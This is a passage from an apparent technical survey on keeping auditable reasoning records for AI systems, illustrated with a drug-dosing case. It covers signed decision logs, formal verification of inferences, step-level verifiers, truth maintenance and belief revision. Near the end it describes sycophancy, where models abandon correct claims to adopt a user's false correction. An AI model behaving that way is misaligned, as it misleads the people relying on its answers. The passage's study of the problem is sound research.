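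A record can also leave the order of events unclear. Bradley B (2026) points out in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, a draft from a software company, that matching hashes in two systems show only that the systems agree about what happened. If the hospital's record and the drug cabinet's record both show an approved dose of 300 mg, the approval may still have come after the drug was released. Bradley B suggests having each approval create a single-use code that the cabinet needs before it will open. Because the code did not exist before the approval, a release that used it must have come later. A signature shows what the clinician decided only if it was made at the time of the decision. If it was made when an auditor asked for the file, it shows only what the file contained that day.

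### Unsupported beliefs and open conflicts

A format that requires a reason for every claim encourages people and models to make one up. Clifford therefore requires that a system be able to record a belief with an empty list of evidence, to show explicitly that nothing supports it. TRACE can similarly mark a part of the argument as absent. In Mashayekhi's format, entry A refers to nothing, and a reader can't tell whether the weight has no support or nobody has entered the support yet.

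Clifford's format also has an entry for conflicts. In the dosing case, one belief affirms that the patient weighs 80 kg and a later one denies it. The conflict entry names both, and the system must keep both. Overwriting the weight would erase the only sign that anyone had been unsure. When someone settles the conflict, the entry records who did so, when, by what method and which belief they kept. A conflict can also stay open indefinitely, and Clifford treats this as an honest result if nobody knows which scale was right.

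The draft's most useful idea may be its division of checks into verified and attested. A reader can settle a verified check from the record alone, for example whether cited evidence is present or a hash matches. An attested check requires the reader to trust the system, for example about whether an approver's name came from a real login. Clifford recommends that any report on a record give the number of each. As of September 2026, Clifford had written every known implementation of the format, so nobody has yet tested whether others can use it.

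Keeping everything also conflicts with a patient's right to have data deleted. Clifford notes that rewriting the history defeats the purpose of the record, and that marking the data as deleted leaves it in place. The draft recommends storing a hash of a sensitive document instead of its text, so that whoever holds the document can show it is unchanged. This works for a long report but would not hide a patient's weight stored on its own, because anyone could hash every plausible weight and look for the match.

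### How much of the model's working to keep

Mashayekhi wants the shared entries to be enough for an audit, so no system may require another to reveal its private chain of thought as a condition of taking part. A system may presumably volunteer it. The core fields also omit prompts, model names and details of tool calls. This makes it easier for competing companies to take part and keeps some personal data out of the shared file. But Mashayekhi warns that leaving out the chain of thought does not by itself remove personal data or secrets.

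Others want the record to include more. Marchal and colleagues would have an agent explain how it reached its conclusion, and Rasheed and colleagues would store the reasoning steps as a graph. Farley (2026), in *Knowledge Units for Multi-Model Deliberation*, would record which models took part. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want records of prompts, tool calls and the tasks that agents pass to each other. Their examples of what an agent should disclose include only things another program could observe, not hidden reasoning.

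Keeping prompts seems better justified than keeping the chain of thought. Suppose the model still recommends 400 mg after the clinician has entered 60 kg. Mashayekhi's entries might show that the model considered the old weight, but not whether it ever received the new one. The saved prompt would show this. If it contained 60 kg, the model failed to use the correction. Otherwise, the surrounding software failed to pass the correction on, which needs a different repair. A chain of thought would add only the model's own account, which may not accurately describe how it reached the recommendation.

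It also matters who keeps the log. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, users, agents and outside services each record their own part, and a separate auditing service collects and signs the results. They argue that an agent's record of itself may be useful for monitoring but cannot, on its own, give an outsider proof the agent cannot later deny. The dosing model's entry that it received 60 kg would be stronger evidence if the hospital's own software had logged the same message. No common format for such records exists yet. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting on a possible working group, lists a data model for records as something the group would have to create from scratch.

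## Checking whether each inference holds

A record can contain every claim and every link and still include a step that doesn't follow. The 400 mg dose rests on three recorded claims, and a checker has to confirm that 400 mg follows from them. The step can be translated into formal logic so that a program can test whether it is valid, or a trained model can read the step and judge it. Some steps, such as trusting a guideline, are reasonable without being certain. For these, a checker can ask the standard questions for that kind of argument and record the objections.

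### The dose as a formula

Let K stand for "kidney function is normal", w for the weight in kilograms and d for the dose in milligrams. The three premises become:

- K
- w = 80
- K → d = 5 × w (if K is true, the dose is five times the weight)

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true together. To test whether d = 400 follows, the checker adds its opposite, d ≠ 400, to the premises and runs the solver. No values fit, because the premises make d equal 5 × 80, so the conclusion follows. If nobody had entered the kidney result, the solver would find values that fit, such as K false and d = 0. The clinician can see from that counterexample which premise is missing.

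In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a language model supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The proof can come from an unreliable source, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of combining neural networks with formal checkers, cites a system that reached 95 per cent on miniF2F, a set of formally stated mathematics problems, with the Lean kernel certifying every accepted step.

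Solvers and kernels can only check formulas, but people and language models mostly write in natural language. Formally checking an ordinary conversation therefore requires translating it into formulas, which is usually done by another language model.

### VeriCoT, from sentence to verdict

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's chain of thought one sentence at a time. Its example is a benefits question about Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, that a child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies, and that Charlie therefore qualifies.

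The software keeps a list of accepted formulas, which is empty at first. A language model translates each sentence into a formula, adding new terms such as "age" when it needs them. If translation fails repeatedly, the software marks the sentence untranslatable. Otherwise, the solver compares the formula with the list. If the formula contradicts the list, the sentence counts as a contradiction. If the formula follows from the list, the software adds it to the list.

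Most sentences do neither, because people and models leave premises unstated. The software then prompts a language model for premises that would support the sentence, taken from the question, a supplied document or common sense. It discards any that conflict with the list and runs the solver again. For "Charlie is at most 18", the model supplies the common-sense premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year. For the rule about children, it finds a broader rule in the document covering everyone under 21 who lives with a parent. Each premise keeps a label showing its source. If the model finds no suitable premise, the sentence is ungrounded.

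These verdicts are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that the false step "Charlie is at most 15" would count as a contradiction. By their own definitions it would be ungrounded, since a person who is at most 18 could be 12. The solver could find a contradiction only if the list also contained a lower limit on Charlie's age.

The researchers tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. They also showed the model its errors and had it rewrite its reasoning.

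| | Logic puzzles | Biomedical | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers that were correct | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Chains of thought that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among those that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Passed after rewriting | 60.1% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| All answers correct after rewriting | 74.1% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

For the puzzles, a chain that passes the check raises the chance of a correct answer from 76 to 94 per cent, but for the biomedical questions it adds only three points. Most tax-law answers were right, yet about 85 per cent of the chains failed. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. Rewriting raised the pass rates by 8 to 15 points but hardly changed how many answers were right, so the model was mostly giving better-supported reasons for answers of the same quality.

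The search for premises is also a weak point. The software prompts the model for any premise that would make the step follow, so the model may invent one. A second language model therefore judges the premises, and in tax law it found only 83.9 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable.

### A rulebook translated in advance

A company with fixed policies can translate them into formal rules once, have an expert correct the result, and check every later answer against it. Amazon sells a service that does this, Automated Reasoning checks, for chatbots in regulated industries. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model turns the policy document into variables and rules. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a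 conclusion, and a solver tests whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree before the service gives a verdict on the answer.

The verdict is "valid" if the rules force the conclusion and "invalid" if they rule it out. It is "impossible" if the stated facts contradict the rules, and "satisfiable" if the conclusion could be either true or false. With the dosing guideline as the rulebook, "The patient weighs 80 kg, so the dose is 400 mg" would get the verdict "satisfiable", along with a scenario in which the patient's kidneys are impaired. Three other verdicts cover text that is too complex, text the rulebook has no terms for, and translations that disagree.

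In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax. If the visitor buys $15 of park credit for $9, their discount falls from 40 to 25 per cent, but the total drops to $35.34. The solver finds this case, but two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

An and colleagues compared the service with other methods on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each pair three times. The answer deserved approval in 1,131 of the resulting 1,689 decisions.

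| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judgements agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| LINC, an earlier solver-based system | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |

The service approved only 14.9 per cent of the answers it should have approved. An and colleagues emphasise its 99.4 per cent "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They defend this trade-off by arguing that a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person, while a wrong approval can cause harm. That is reasonable for refunds, if the company has enough staff to handle the rejections. But anyone who receives an approval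 needs to know that about one in 18 approvals was wrong. In the announcement *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims up to 99 per cent accuracy "at detecting correct responses". On this test, 42.4 per cent of the service's decisions were correct.

The language-model judges, which used no formulas, approved more than twice as many good answers as the solver did, and their approvals were nearly as reliable. But the solver also gives an explanation that someone else can check, either the rules it used or a counterexample.

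Nobody had corrected the rulebooks for that test. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of expert correction raised the share of good answers approved from 25.0 to 45.5 per cent and eliminated both wrong approvals. The case study had only 62 test items, about two-thirds of which had been available during the correction. The expert also had to settle questions the policy left open. For example, the policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim one. It also denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions several passages later, and the translator had missed that these limited the rule.

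### "No other medicine conflicts"

The dosing calculation is easy to translate because its terms are numbers. Claim 5 in the same record, that no other medicine conflicts, is much harder. A first attempt might be:

For every medicine m: if the patient takes m, then m does not conflict with the drug.

Suppose the chart lists two medicines and neither conflicts. The solver still can't derive claim 5, because the patient might take a third. The clinician assumed, without saying so, that the chart lists everything the patient takes. Exposing this assumption is the most useful thing the translation does, because the assumption is often false. Patients buy painkillers and herbal remedies without telling anyone.

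The words also need to be defined. "Conflicts" could mean any known interaction or only a dangerous one, and the answer may depend on the dose. "Takes" could exclude a drug the patient stopped yesterday, although it may still be in the blood. A clinician settles such points from context, but they must be explicit in a formula. An and colleagues say their service translates some things badly, including implicit assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, which applies the same approach to detecting fallacies, also treats unstated background knowledge as a key difficulty.

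### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose the translator instead writes that the patient takes at least one medicine that does not conflict. If one of the two medicines on the chart conflicts and the other does not, the solver will prove this statement from the one that does not. The proof is valid, but the record shows a pass beside the false claim "No other medicine conflicts".

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, measured how often such errors escape notice. They collected 950 language-model translations of 197 problems. Each translation ran without error and gave the same solver verdict as a reference translation. The solver then tested whether each translation was logically equivalent to its reference, and 260 (27 per cent) were not, which comparing verdicts alone would have missed. A typical error is a reversed comparison, with "greater than" in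 place of "less than".

The figure comes from one test set and may not hold for hospital records or refund policies. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, does not compare models empirically, so there is little basis for saying which translator to trust. A translation that differs from the reference may also be a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence. When Singh and colleagues had a panel of language models review disputed cases, the majority verdict often differed from the result of the equivalence test.

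One safeguard is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system that uses this round trip to find which translation step failed and then repairs only that step. However, translating back did little better than chance at detecting the errors that Singh and colleagues studied. They scored detectors by how often each ranks a good translation above a bad one, so 0.5 is chance. Translating back scored 0.578 on part of the data. On the full set, a vote among five samples scored 0.863, and a model they had trained for the purpose scored 0.961. The trained model's score fell to 0.642 on one unfamiliar style of problem. A protocol could therefore require a trained checker for translations, but the checker's result would be a probability, and the solver's certainty would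 apply only to the steps after translation.

Research on software has the same gap. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) uses AI agents to translate programs into a language that a formal verifier can read, but it does not claim end-to-end verification, partly because no formal proof covers all the translations.

### Models that judge each step

A step-level verifier is a trained model that reads numbered steps in ordinary language, without translating them first, and either marks each one or names the first that is wrong. Some verifiers, called process reward models, give only a score, while others write out an assessment first. In a typical prompt, from *PRISM* (2026), the verifier must return a short note and a mark of +1, 0 or −1 for each step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three ways a verifier can fail: accepting a wrong solution, rejecting a correct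 one, and detecting that a solution is wrong but identifying the wrong step as the error.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 verifiers on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Expert annotators spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them as incorrect. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect items. A verifier that marks every step correct scores 50 per cent in the first column.

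| Verifier | Judging each step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 41.8% |

The weaker verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it caught only about 14 per cent of the incorrect steps. The last model in the table had led ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark, with a score of 78.3, but it scored 37.3 on a comparable measure here, which penalises uneven performance. A verifier's results on simple problems therefore don't reliably predict its results on hard ones.

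All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are much better at mathematics, so current systems would probably score higher. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still describes such errors as difficult for strong verifiers to detect, but it cites benchmarks from 2025. The second column matters more for tracing an error to its source, and even GPT-5 did noticeably worse on that measure than at judging steps one by one.

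Pandit and colleagues also count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and the prompt in *PRISM* has the same rule. This suits an olympiad, where the whole proof has to be right. In a record, it confuses whether a step's premises are true with whether the step follows from them. If the patient weighs 60 kg, not the recorded 80 kg, the 400 mg dose is wrong, but the multiplication that produced it is still correct. A reviewer needs to know that the error is in the weight, so a protocol should have the verifier judge each step assuming its premises are true.

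### Questions for uncertain steps

The dosing rule is in the record because it comes from a guideline. No solver can prove that a guideline is right, but the guideline is still a good reason to believe the rule. Douglas Walton and two co-authors catalogued about sixty patterns of argument like this one, which they called schemes, each with critical questions about how it can fail. An argument of this kind is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion until someone finds a good enough objection.

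For an appeal to expert opinion, the questions include whether the source is an expert in this field, what exactly it asserted, whether other experts agree, and what evidence it relied on. A clinician asking these would notice if the guideline concerned children and the patient was an adult. The step to "Give 400 mg" is practical reasoning, and its questions are whether the action achieves the goal, what the alternatives and side effects are, whether it conflicts with other goals, and whether it is feasible. Asking whether the action achieves the goal brings up the premise missing from the original table, that this patient should have the drug at all.

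Chang and Chang build these questions into TRACE. The software identifies the argument's scheme, checks the argument against that scheme's questions, and records which ones the author answered, which the author avoided, and which defeat the argument. It also calculates the share of applicable questions that were answered. Where a formal test exists, its result replaces the informal answer. For example, if someone argues that a drug causes a side effect because the two occur together, one question is whether a third factor causes both, and a statistical analysis may settle it.

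An objection can also be challenged. To handle this, Chang and Chang use computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's rule that an argument stands if every argument that attacks it is defeated by one that stands. Suppose a pharmacist objects to the dose because the patient takes a blood thinner, and the clinician replies that the patient stopped it last month. If nobody challenges the reply, the objection is defeated and the dose stands again. If the pharmacist then produces a prescription from last week, the reply is defeated and the objection stands again. A program can work this out from the record, though it can't tell whether the prescription is genuine.

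TRACE is still untested, and a model that chose the wrong scheme would produce well-organized but irrelevant answers. The share of questions answered doesn't measure how good the answers are, and a fluent model can answer any question.

### After every step has passed

A deduction can pass every check and still start from a wrong weight. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but not that the premises, or the sentences behind the formulas, are correct. Their system also begins the check only after the model has answered. Other systems, covered in a later section, have the solver compute the answer from the formal record.

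Missing evidence is harder to catch than a false premise, because there is no entry to examine. A solver can reveal a gap only if the formulas have a term for it. It can produce a scenario with impaired kidneys because the guideline mentions kidneys. If the patient is allergic to the drug and neither the guideline nor the chart mentions allergies, no counterexample will include the allergy, and every step will pass. A question about side effects might prompt the clinician to ask the patient, but a language model answering it from the same chart would probably report that it found no problem.

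## Withdrawing a claim and everything that rests on it

An error that passes every check may be discovered only after other claims rest on it. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the method programs use to find those claims to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle described a separate module that keeps the beliefs of a larger reasoning program consistent with the reasons for them.

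### Doyle's labels

A reasoning program has to act on assumptions, and some of them will prove wrong. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a design in which a problem solver draws inferences and a truth maintenance system records them. For each claim, the system stores one or more justifications, each a list of other claims that together support it. It labels the claim IN if at least one justification currently holds, and OUT if none does. Premises, such as a weight that someone has entered, are IN without resting on other claims.

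The dosing record looks like this before and after the clinician withdraws the weight of 80 kg.

| No. | Claim | Rests on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kidney function is normal | Premise | IN | IN |
| 2 | The patient weighs 80 kg | Premise | IN | OUT |
| 3 | The dose is 5 mg per kg when kidney function is normal | Premise | IN | IN |
| 4 | The dose is 400 mg | 1, 2 and 3 | IN | OUT |
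| 5 | No other medicine conflicts | Premise | IN | IN |
| 6 | Give 400 mg | 4 and 5 | IN | OUT |

OUT means only that the record no longer contains a good reason to believe the claim, not that the claim is false. When the clinician enters 60 kg, the problem solver recalculates and adds a new claim that the dose is 300 mg, based on claims 1 and 3 and the new weight. The truth maintenance system does no arithmetic, but it keeps the old claims. If the second scale turns out to be the faulty one, the clinician can restore 80 kg, and claims 4 and 6 will come back IN without anyone repeating the calculation.

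The result is only as reliable as the recorded links. Claim 5 stays IN because it rests on the chart alone. If the model had checked for conflicts specifically at a dose of 400 mg, claim 5 should also have cited claim 4, but a program would miss that dependence if nobody recorded it. If the patient has already had the 400 mg, relabelling claim 6 does not undo the dose, so someone has to tell whoever gave the drug.

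Doyle's justifications can also depend on a claim being OUT. The previous section showed that claim 5 assumes the chart lists everything the patient takes. The record can express this assumption by keeping claim 5 IN while the claim "the patient takes a conflicting medicine" is OUT. If the patient mentions a herbal remedy that conflicts, claim 5 goes OUT, and so does claim 6, which depends on it, even though nobody has withdrawn anything.

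Claims that support each other in a circle need special care. Suppose a nurse copies the 400 mg dose into the chart, and the model later cites the chart as further evidence for that dose. When the claim about weight is withdrawn, a careless program would keep both the dose and the chart entry because each supports the other. The lecture slides *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* describe how the system avoids this. The program first lists and temporarily marks the changed claim and everything that follows from it. It then looks for a well-founded justification for each one, meaning a chain of support that does not lead back to the claim itself. The dose and the chart entry have none without the weight, so both go OUT. This precaution matters more with language models than it did in 1979, because a model can easily treat its own earlier output as independent evidence.

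### A second reason for the same dose

Suppose the patient also took the drug last year, and a blood test showed that 400 mg produced the right concentration. The clinician enters this as claim 7, which gives claim 4 a second justification. A technician then reports that the scale is faulty, and the clinician withdraws the recorded weight of 80 kg. Claim 4 stays IN this time, because the blood test supports 400 mg without relying on the weight. A note that 400 mg is usual for someone of 80 kg would not have kept claim 4 IN, since applying the note to this patient also requires claim 2.

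The second weighing gives 60 kg, and the problem solver derives a dose of 300 mg. The record now contains two different doses, both labeled IN. The system treats this as a contradiction and traces both doses back to their premises: the kidney result, the new weight, the guideline and the blood test. This search, called dependency-directed backtracking, skips claim 5 because it played no part in the contradiction. One of the four premises must be withdrawn, but the labels don't show which.

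A system can avoid choosing too early by keeping both possibilities open, as de Kleer proposed in *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986). Each claim carries the sets of assumptions under which it holds, instead of a single label.

| Claim | Holds if one assumes |
|---|---|
| The dose is 400 mg | normal kidneys, 80 kg and the guideline; or last year's blood test |
| The dose is 300 mg | normal kidneys, 60 kg and the guideline |

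The clinician can compare the two doses side by side and see what each one depends on. The program doesn't have to relabel anything when the clinician switches from one weight to the other. It also records combinations of assumptions that cannot all be true, such as 80 kg with 60 kg, and ignores any set that contains one. The drawback is that the number of sets can grow too large to manage, even though the program stores only the smallest sets that support each claim. Twenty assumptions can be combined in more than a million ways.

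### What logic leaves open

The conflict over the dose has a general form in which someone believes p, q, and that p and q together imply r, but r turns out to be false. Here p is the weight of 60 kg, q is normal kidney function, and r is the dose of 300 mg that they imply according to the guideline. If the clinician takes the blood test as proof that 300 mg is wrong, at least three repairs would make the record consistent again.

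| Withdraw | Keep | What would have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weight | Kidney result and guideline | The second scale is faulty too |
| The kidney result | Weight and guideline | The laboratory report is out of date |
| The guideline's rule | Weight and kidney result | This patient is an exception |

The clinician could also withdraw two of the three, or all of them. Logic shows only that they cannot all stay.

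There may have been no mistake. The patient could have weighed 80 kg last year and 60 kg now, in which case 400 mg was right then and 300 mg is right today. Logicians call this an update, because the world has changed, and reserve "revision" for cases where an earlier belief was wrong all along. If the old scale was faulty, someone has to review other patients' doses that were based on its readings, but no such review is needed if the patient lost weight. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the claims in the record are dated.

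The standard theory of such changes dates from 1985 and is named AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows logically from its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three operations on this set. Expansion, written K + p, adds p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. Revision can therefore be built from the other two:

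K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The clinician accepts that the dose is not 300 mg by first giving up the belief that it is, then adding the new claim. AGM sets conditions for rational revision, mainly that the new claim is accepted, that no existing belief is lost if the new claim is compatible with K, and that the result is consistent unless the new claim contradicts itself.

These conditions rule out a lot, but they still allow all three repairs in the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contraction aims for a smaller set of beliefs that no longer implies the rejected claim and has lost nothing unnecessarily. One standard method starts with the largest sets that no longer imply the claim. In the dosing case there are three, each missing one premise. (AGM also includes everything that follows from the premises, but the premises alone are enough to show the method.) Someone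 has to select one or more of these sets, and the new beliefs are whatever the selected sets have in common. A hospital that trusts its laboratory and its guideline more than its scales would select the set without the weight. A hospital with no preference would have to select all three sets, which have nothing in common, so it would lose the weight, the kidney result and the guideline.

AGM shows that a revision meeting all its conditions is equivalent to ranking beliefs by how reluctant one would be to give them up, but it leaves the ranking to the user. Doyle also stressed that a program must choose between alternative systems of belief, and outlined how it could follow rules in doing so. A protocol could base such rules on provenance, for example by ranking a reading from a recently calibrated scale above a weight the patient remembers. A ranking agreed in advance can still be wrong,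 but it lets a reader see why the weight was withdrawn and the guideline kept.

The theory is less useful for working out which beliefs rested on which, because K doesn't distinguish premises from their consequences. The recovery condition for contraction requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores the original set. Suppose a model believes that the patient takes warfarin, and therefore a blood thinner. The clinician says the patient takes no blood thinner, so the model drops both beliefs. It then turns out that the patient does take one, but nobody knows which. Under recovery, the belief about warfarin would return too, although nothing new supports it. In Doyle's system, the warfarin belief would stay OUT until someone gave a reason for it.

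### Models that keep using a withdrawn claim

A language model in an ordinary chat has neither labels nor a ranking. The old weight and the new one are both in the text it works from, and nothing forces it to prefer the new one. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 200,000 simulated conversations by Philippe Laban and three co-authors. Models did 39 per cent worse on average when information was spread over several turns than when it all came in one. They often failed to revise a wrong assumption after later turns contradicted it. The paper also cites a study of real conversations, which found that models start a clarification about a third as often as people do and that early misunderstandings predict later breakdowns.

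He and colleagues track claims outside the language model. A language model called the Interpreter reads each utterance and assigns it one or more of eight operations. An ordinary program, the engine, applies these operations to a dependency map that stores every claim, what it rests on and whether it still stands. The examples below use the dosing case.

| Operation | Example | Effect on the map |
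|---|---|---|
| OBSERVE | "The patient weighs 80 kg." | Adds an active claim |
| HYPOTHESIZE | "Then the dose should be 400 mg." | Adds an active claim, linked to its supports |
| SUPPORT | "The pharmacist gets the same figure." | Links a further support to the claim |
| UNDERMINE | "That scale has been reading high." | Marks the claim as weakened |
| REVISE | "The patient does not weigh 80 kg." | Marks the claim as abandoned |
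| EXPAND-AWARENESS | "This could be an allergy." | Adds a possibility nobody had considered |
| RESOLVE | "Agreed, 400 mg." | Marks the claim as resolved |
| QUESTION | "Why is the blood level so low?" | Stores an open question |

Before the model's next message goes out, the engine can check whether it is grounded. The engine starts from the message's claim and follows the links to all the claims it rests on. The message passes only if every claim along the way is active or resolved. If the clinician has withdrawn the 80 kg and the model again recommends giving 400 mg, the engine goes from claim 6 to claim 4 to claim 2, finds that claim 2 is abandoned, and flags the message. To find what a correction affects, the engine follows the links in the opposite direction. From claim 2 it reaches claim 4 and then claim 6, and reports both for reconsideration without changing their labels.

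The search has to follow the links to the end. If it stopped after one step, it would find the calculated dose but miss the instruction to give it. He and colleagues tested this on 64 scenarios from medical and financial case files in which the correct dependencies were already known. The one-step search found exactly the right claims in 13 scenarios, and the full search did so in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain of steps, and 61 when it read the whole record of about 51,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). A model given a good record can therefore do this almost as well as the engine, but the engine gives the same answer every time and takes less than a millionth of a second.

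The check is stricter than Doyle's when a claim has a second justification, because it requires every recorded support to hold. If the clinician adds last year's blood test as support for 400 mg and then withdraws the weight, the engine flags the dose, while Doyle's system would keep it because the blood test is enough on its own. Each extra piece of evidence therefore gives the claim another way to be flagged. That is tolerable if a flag only prompts a second look, but over a long conversation it could lead to many unnecessary reviews of well-supported claims.

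### What the verifier improved

In the main experiments, models answered questions using only the claims that the engine selected from its map. He and colleagues compared this with the model reading the text unaided, and with retrieval, where software picks out the statements whose wording is most similar to the question. ReviseQA is a set of 930 logic problems. The model judges a conclusion, someone edits the premises, and the model judges it again, for seven edits in all. The other test, from a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench, supplies a long list of numbered facts, over a third of which later entries replace, and asks for the current values. Some questions need a single fact, and others need a chain of several. The results for GPT-4o were:

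| Questions answered correctly | Alone | With retrieval | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, both of the first two edits | 47.6% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits | 16.1% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| MemoryAgentBench, single fact | 40.0% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| MemoryAgentBench, chain of facts | 6.0% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

The figures for GPT-4o alone on MemoryAgentBench cover only the shortest list. Smaller models gained even more. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered 97.5 per cent of the single-fact questions correctly with the verifier, slightly more than GPT-4o did with retrieval.

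Not all of this improvement comes from withdrawing old claims. On ReviseQA, the retrieval software already searched the text as it stood after each edit, so the verifier's lead over it probably reflects a better choice of premises. In a further experiment on MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o's score on chain questions rose from 13.0 to 30.5 per cent when the same retrieval software searched only the facts that still stood. The rest of the rise, to 73.8 per cent, came from following the links between facts. The benchmark itself is also flawed, because for 61 of the 400 chain questions, He and colleagues could reach the expected answer only through a fact that the list had since replaced.

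The test closest to ordinary use had 20 long conversations on open topics. When someone had later revised part of the evidence for a question, the verifier scored 0.249 out of 1 on average and retrieval scored 0.202. When all the evidence still stood, the verifier scored 0.347 and retrieval 0.353, and the difference was not significant for any of the models. The verifier helps when evidence has been revised, as one would expect, but the scores remain low. Even on ReviseQA, GPT-4o with the verifier made at least one mistake in about two-thirds of the problems with seven edits.

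### The map and the conversation

He and colleagues prove that a search from a withdrawn claim returns exactly the claims that have a recorded path to it. The proof covers only the links recorded in the map, so if the Interpreter missed the link between the weight and the dose, the engine will keep the dose after the weight is withdrawn. The check also assumes that the software has already matched the model's new message to the right claim in the map. For example, it can check a message that says "give the usual amount" only if it has matched that message to claim 6.

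The map's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. On ReviseQA, where each edit is an explicit instruction, GPT-4o as Interpreter recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 cases where an edit removed a premise the conclusion depended on. Question-answering results almost didn't change when GPT-4o built the map from raw text instead of receiving the edits in structured form.

People rarely speak so clearly. He and colleagues also wrote a 13-turn dialogue in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure. They first suspect that an overloaded database is causing failed logins. One of them then notices that the error message doesn't fit that explanation, the group drops the idea, and another engineer suggests that the failed logins are overloading the database. The best Interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4 with full definitions of the operations and a summary of the current map, had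 an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of assigned operations that were right with the share of correct operations that were found, and 1 is perfect. The Interpreter assigned exactly the right set of operations in 63 per cent of turns, or about eight of the 13.

Its results were worse at the four key turns, where the engineers drop an idea or see the problem in a new way. Retraction depends on these turns. Its F1 was 0.83, and it chose the full set of operations correctly only 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4o got the full set right 50 per cent of the time but had a lower F1 of 0.74. The scores cover only the choice of operations. They do not show whether the Interpreter would record the right links between the engineers' claims, because the links in the 64 scenarios were supplied in advance.

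The definition of REVISE would cause trouble in the dosing case, because it covers an utterance only if the speaker explicitly withdraws or contradicts an earlier claim. If the clinician just says "the patient weighs 60 kg", the definitions make this another OBSERVE. The map would then hold two active weights, and a recommendation of 400 mg would still pass the check. For MemoryAgentBench, He and colleagues used a different rule, under which a new value replaces the old one. A communication protocol could avoid the ambiguity by having the clinician mark the message as a correction and name the claim it corrects. This takes a few seconds and removes the step at which the Interpreter was least reliable.

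All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. A current model would probably interpret the engineers' dialogue more accurately. It might also need less help with the questions, so the gains in the table may not carry over. GPT-4o used 96,600 tokens to read a list of about 6,000 tokens into the map, so the map saves tokens over rereading the whole list each time only after 17 questions.

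### Models that accept any correction

A model can also drop a claim too easily. If the user objects, it may apologise and adopt the user's version even when its own was right, which researchers call sycophancy. Careful record-keeping makes this worse, because a false correction spreads through the record as efficiently as a true one. AGM doesn't prevent this, since its first condition is that the new claim is accepted.

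In September 2026, Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tested a rule for deciding when a system should give way. The system stores its beliefs with a confidence between 0 and 1, and can look things up in a small collection of documents. When a user disputes a stored belief, the rule is:

The AI system should accept a correction if the confidence in the stored belief is below 0.75 or if the documents support the correction. Otherwise, it should keep the belief and log the refusal.

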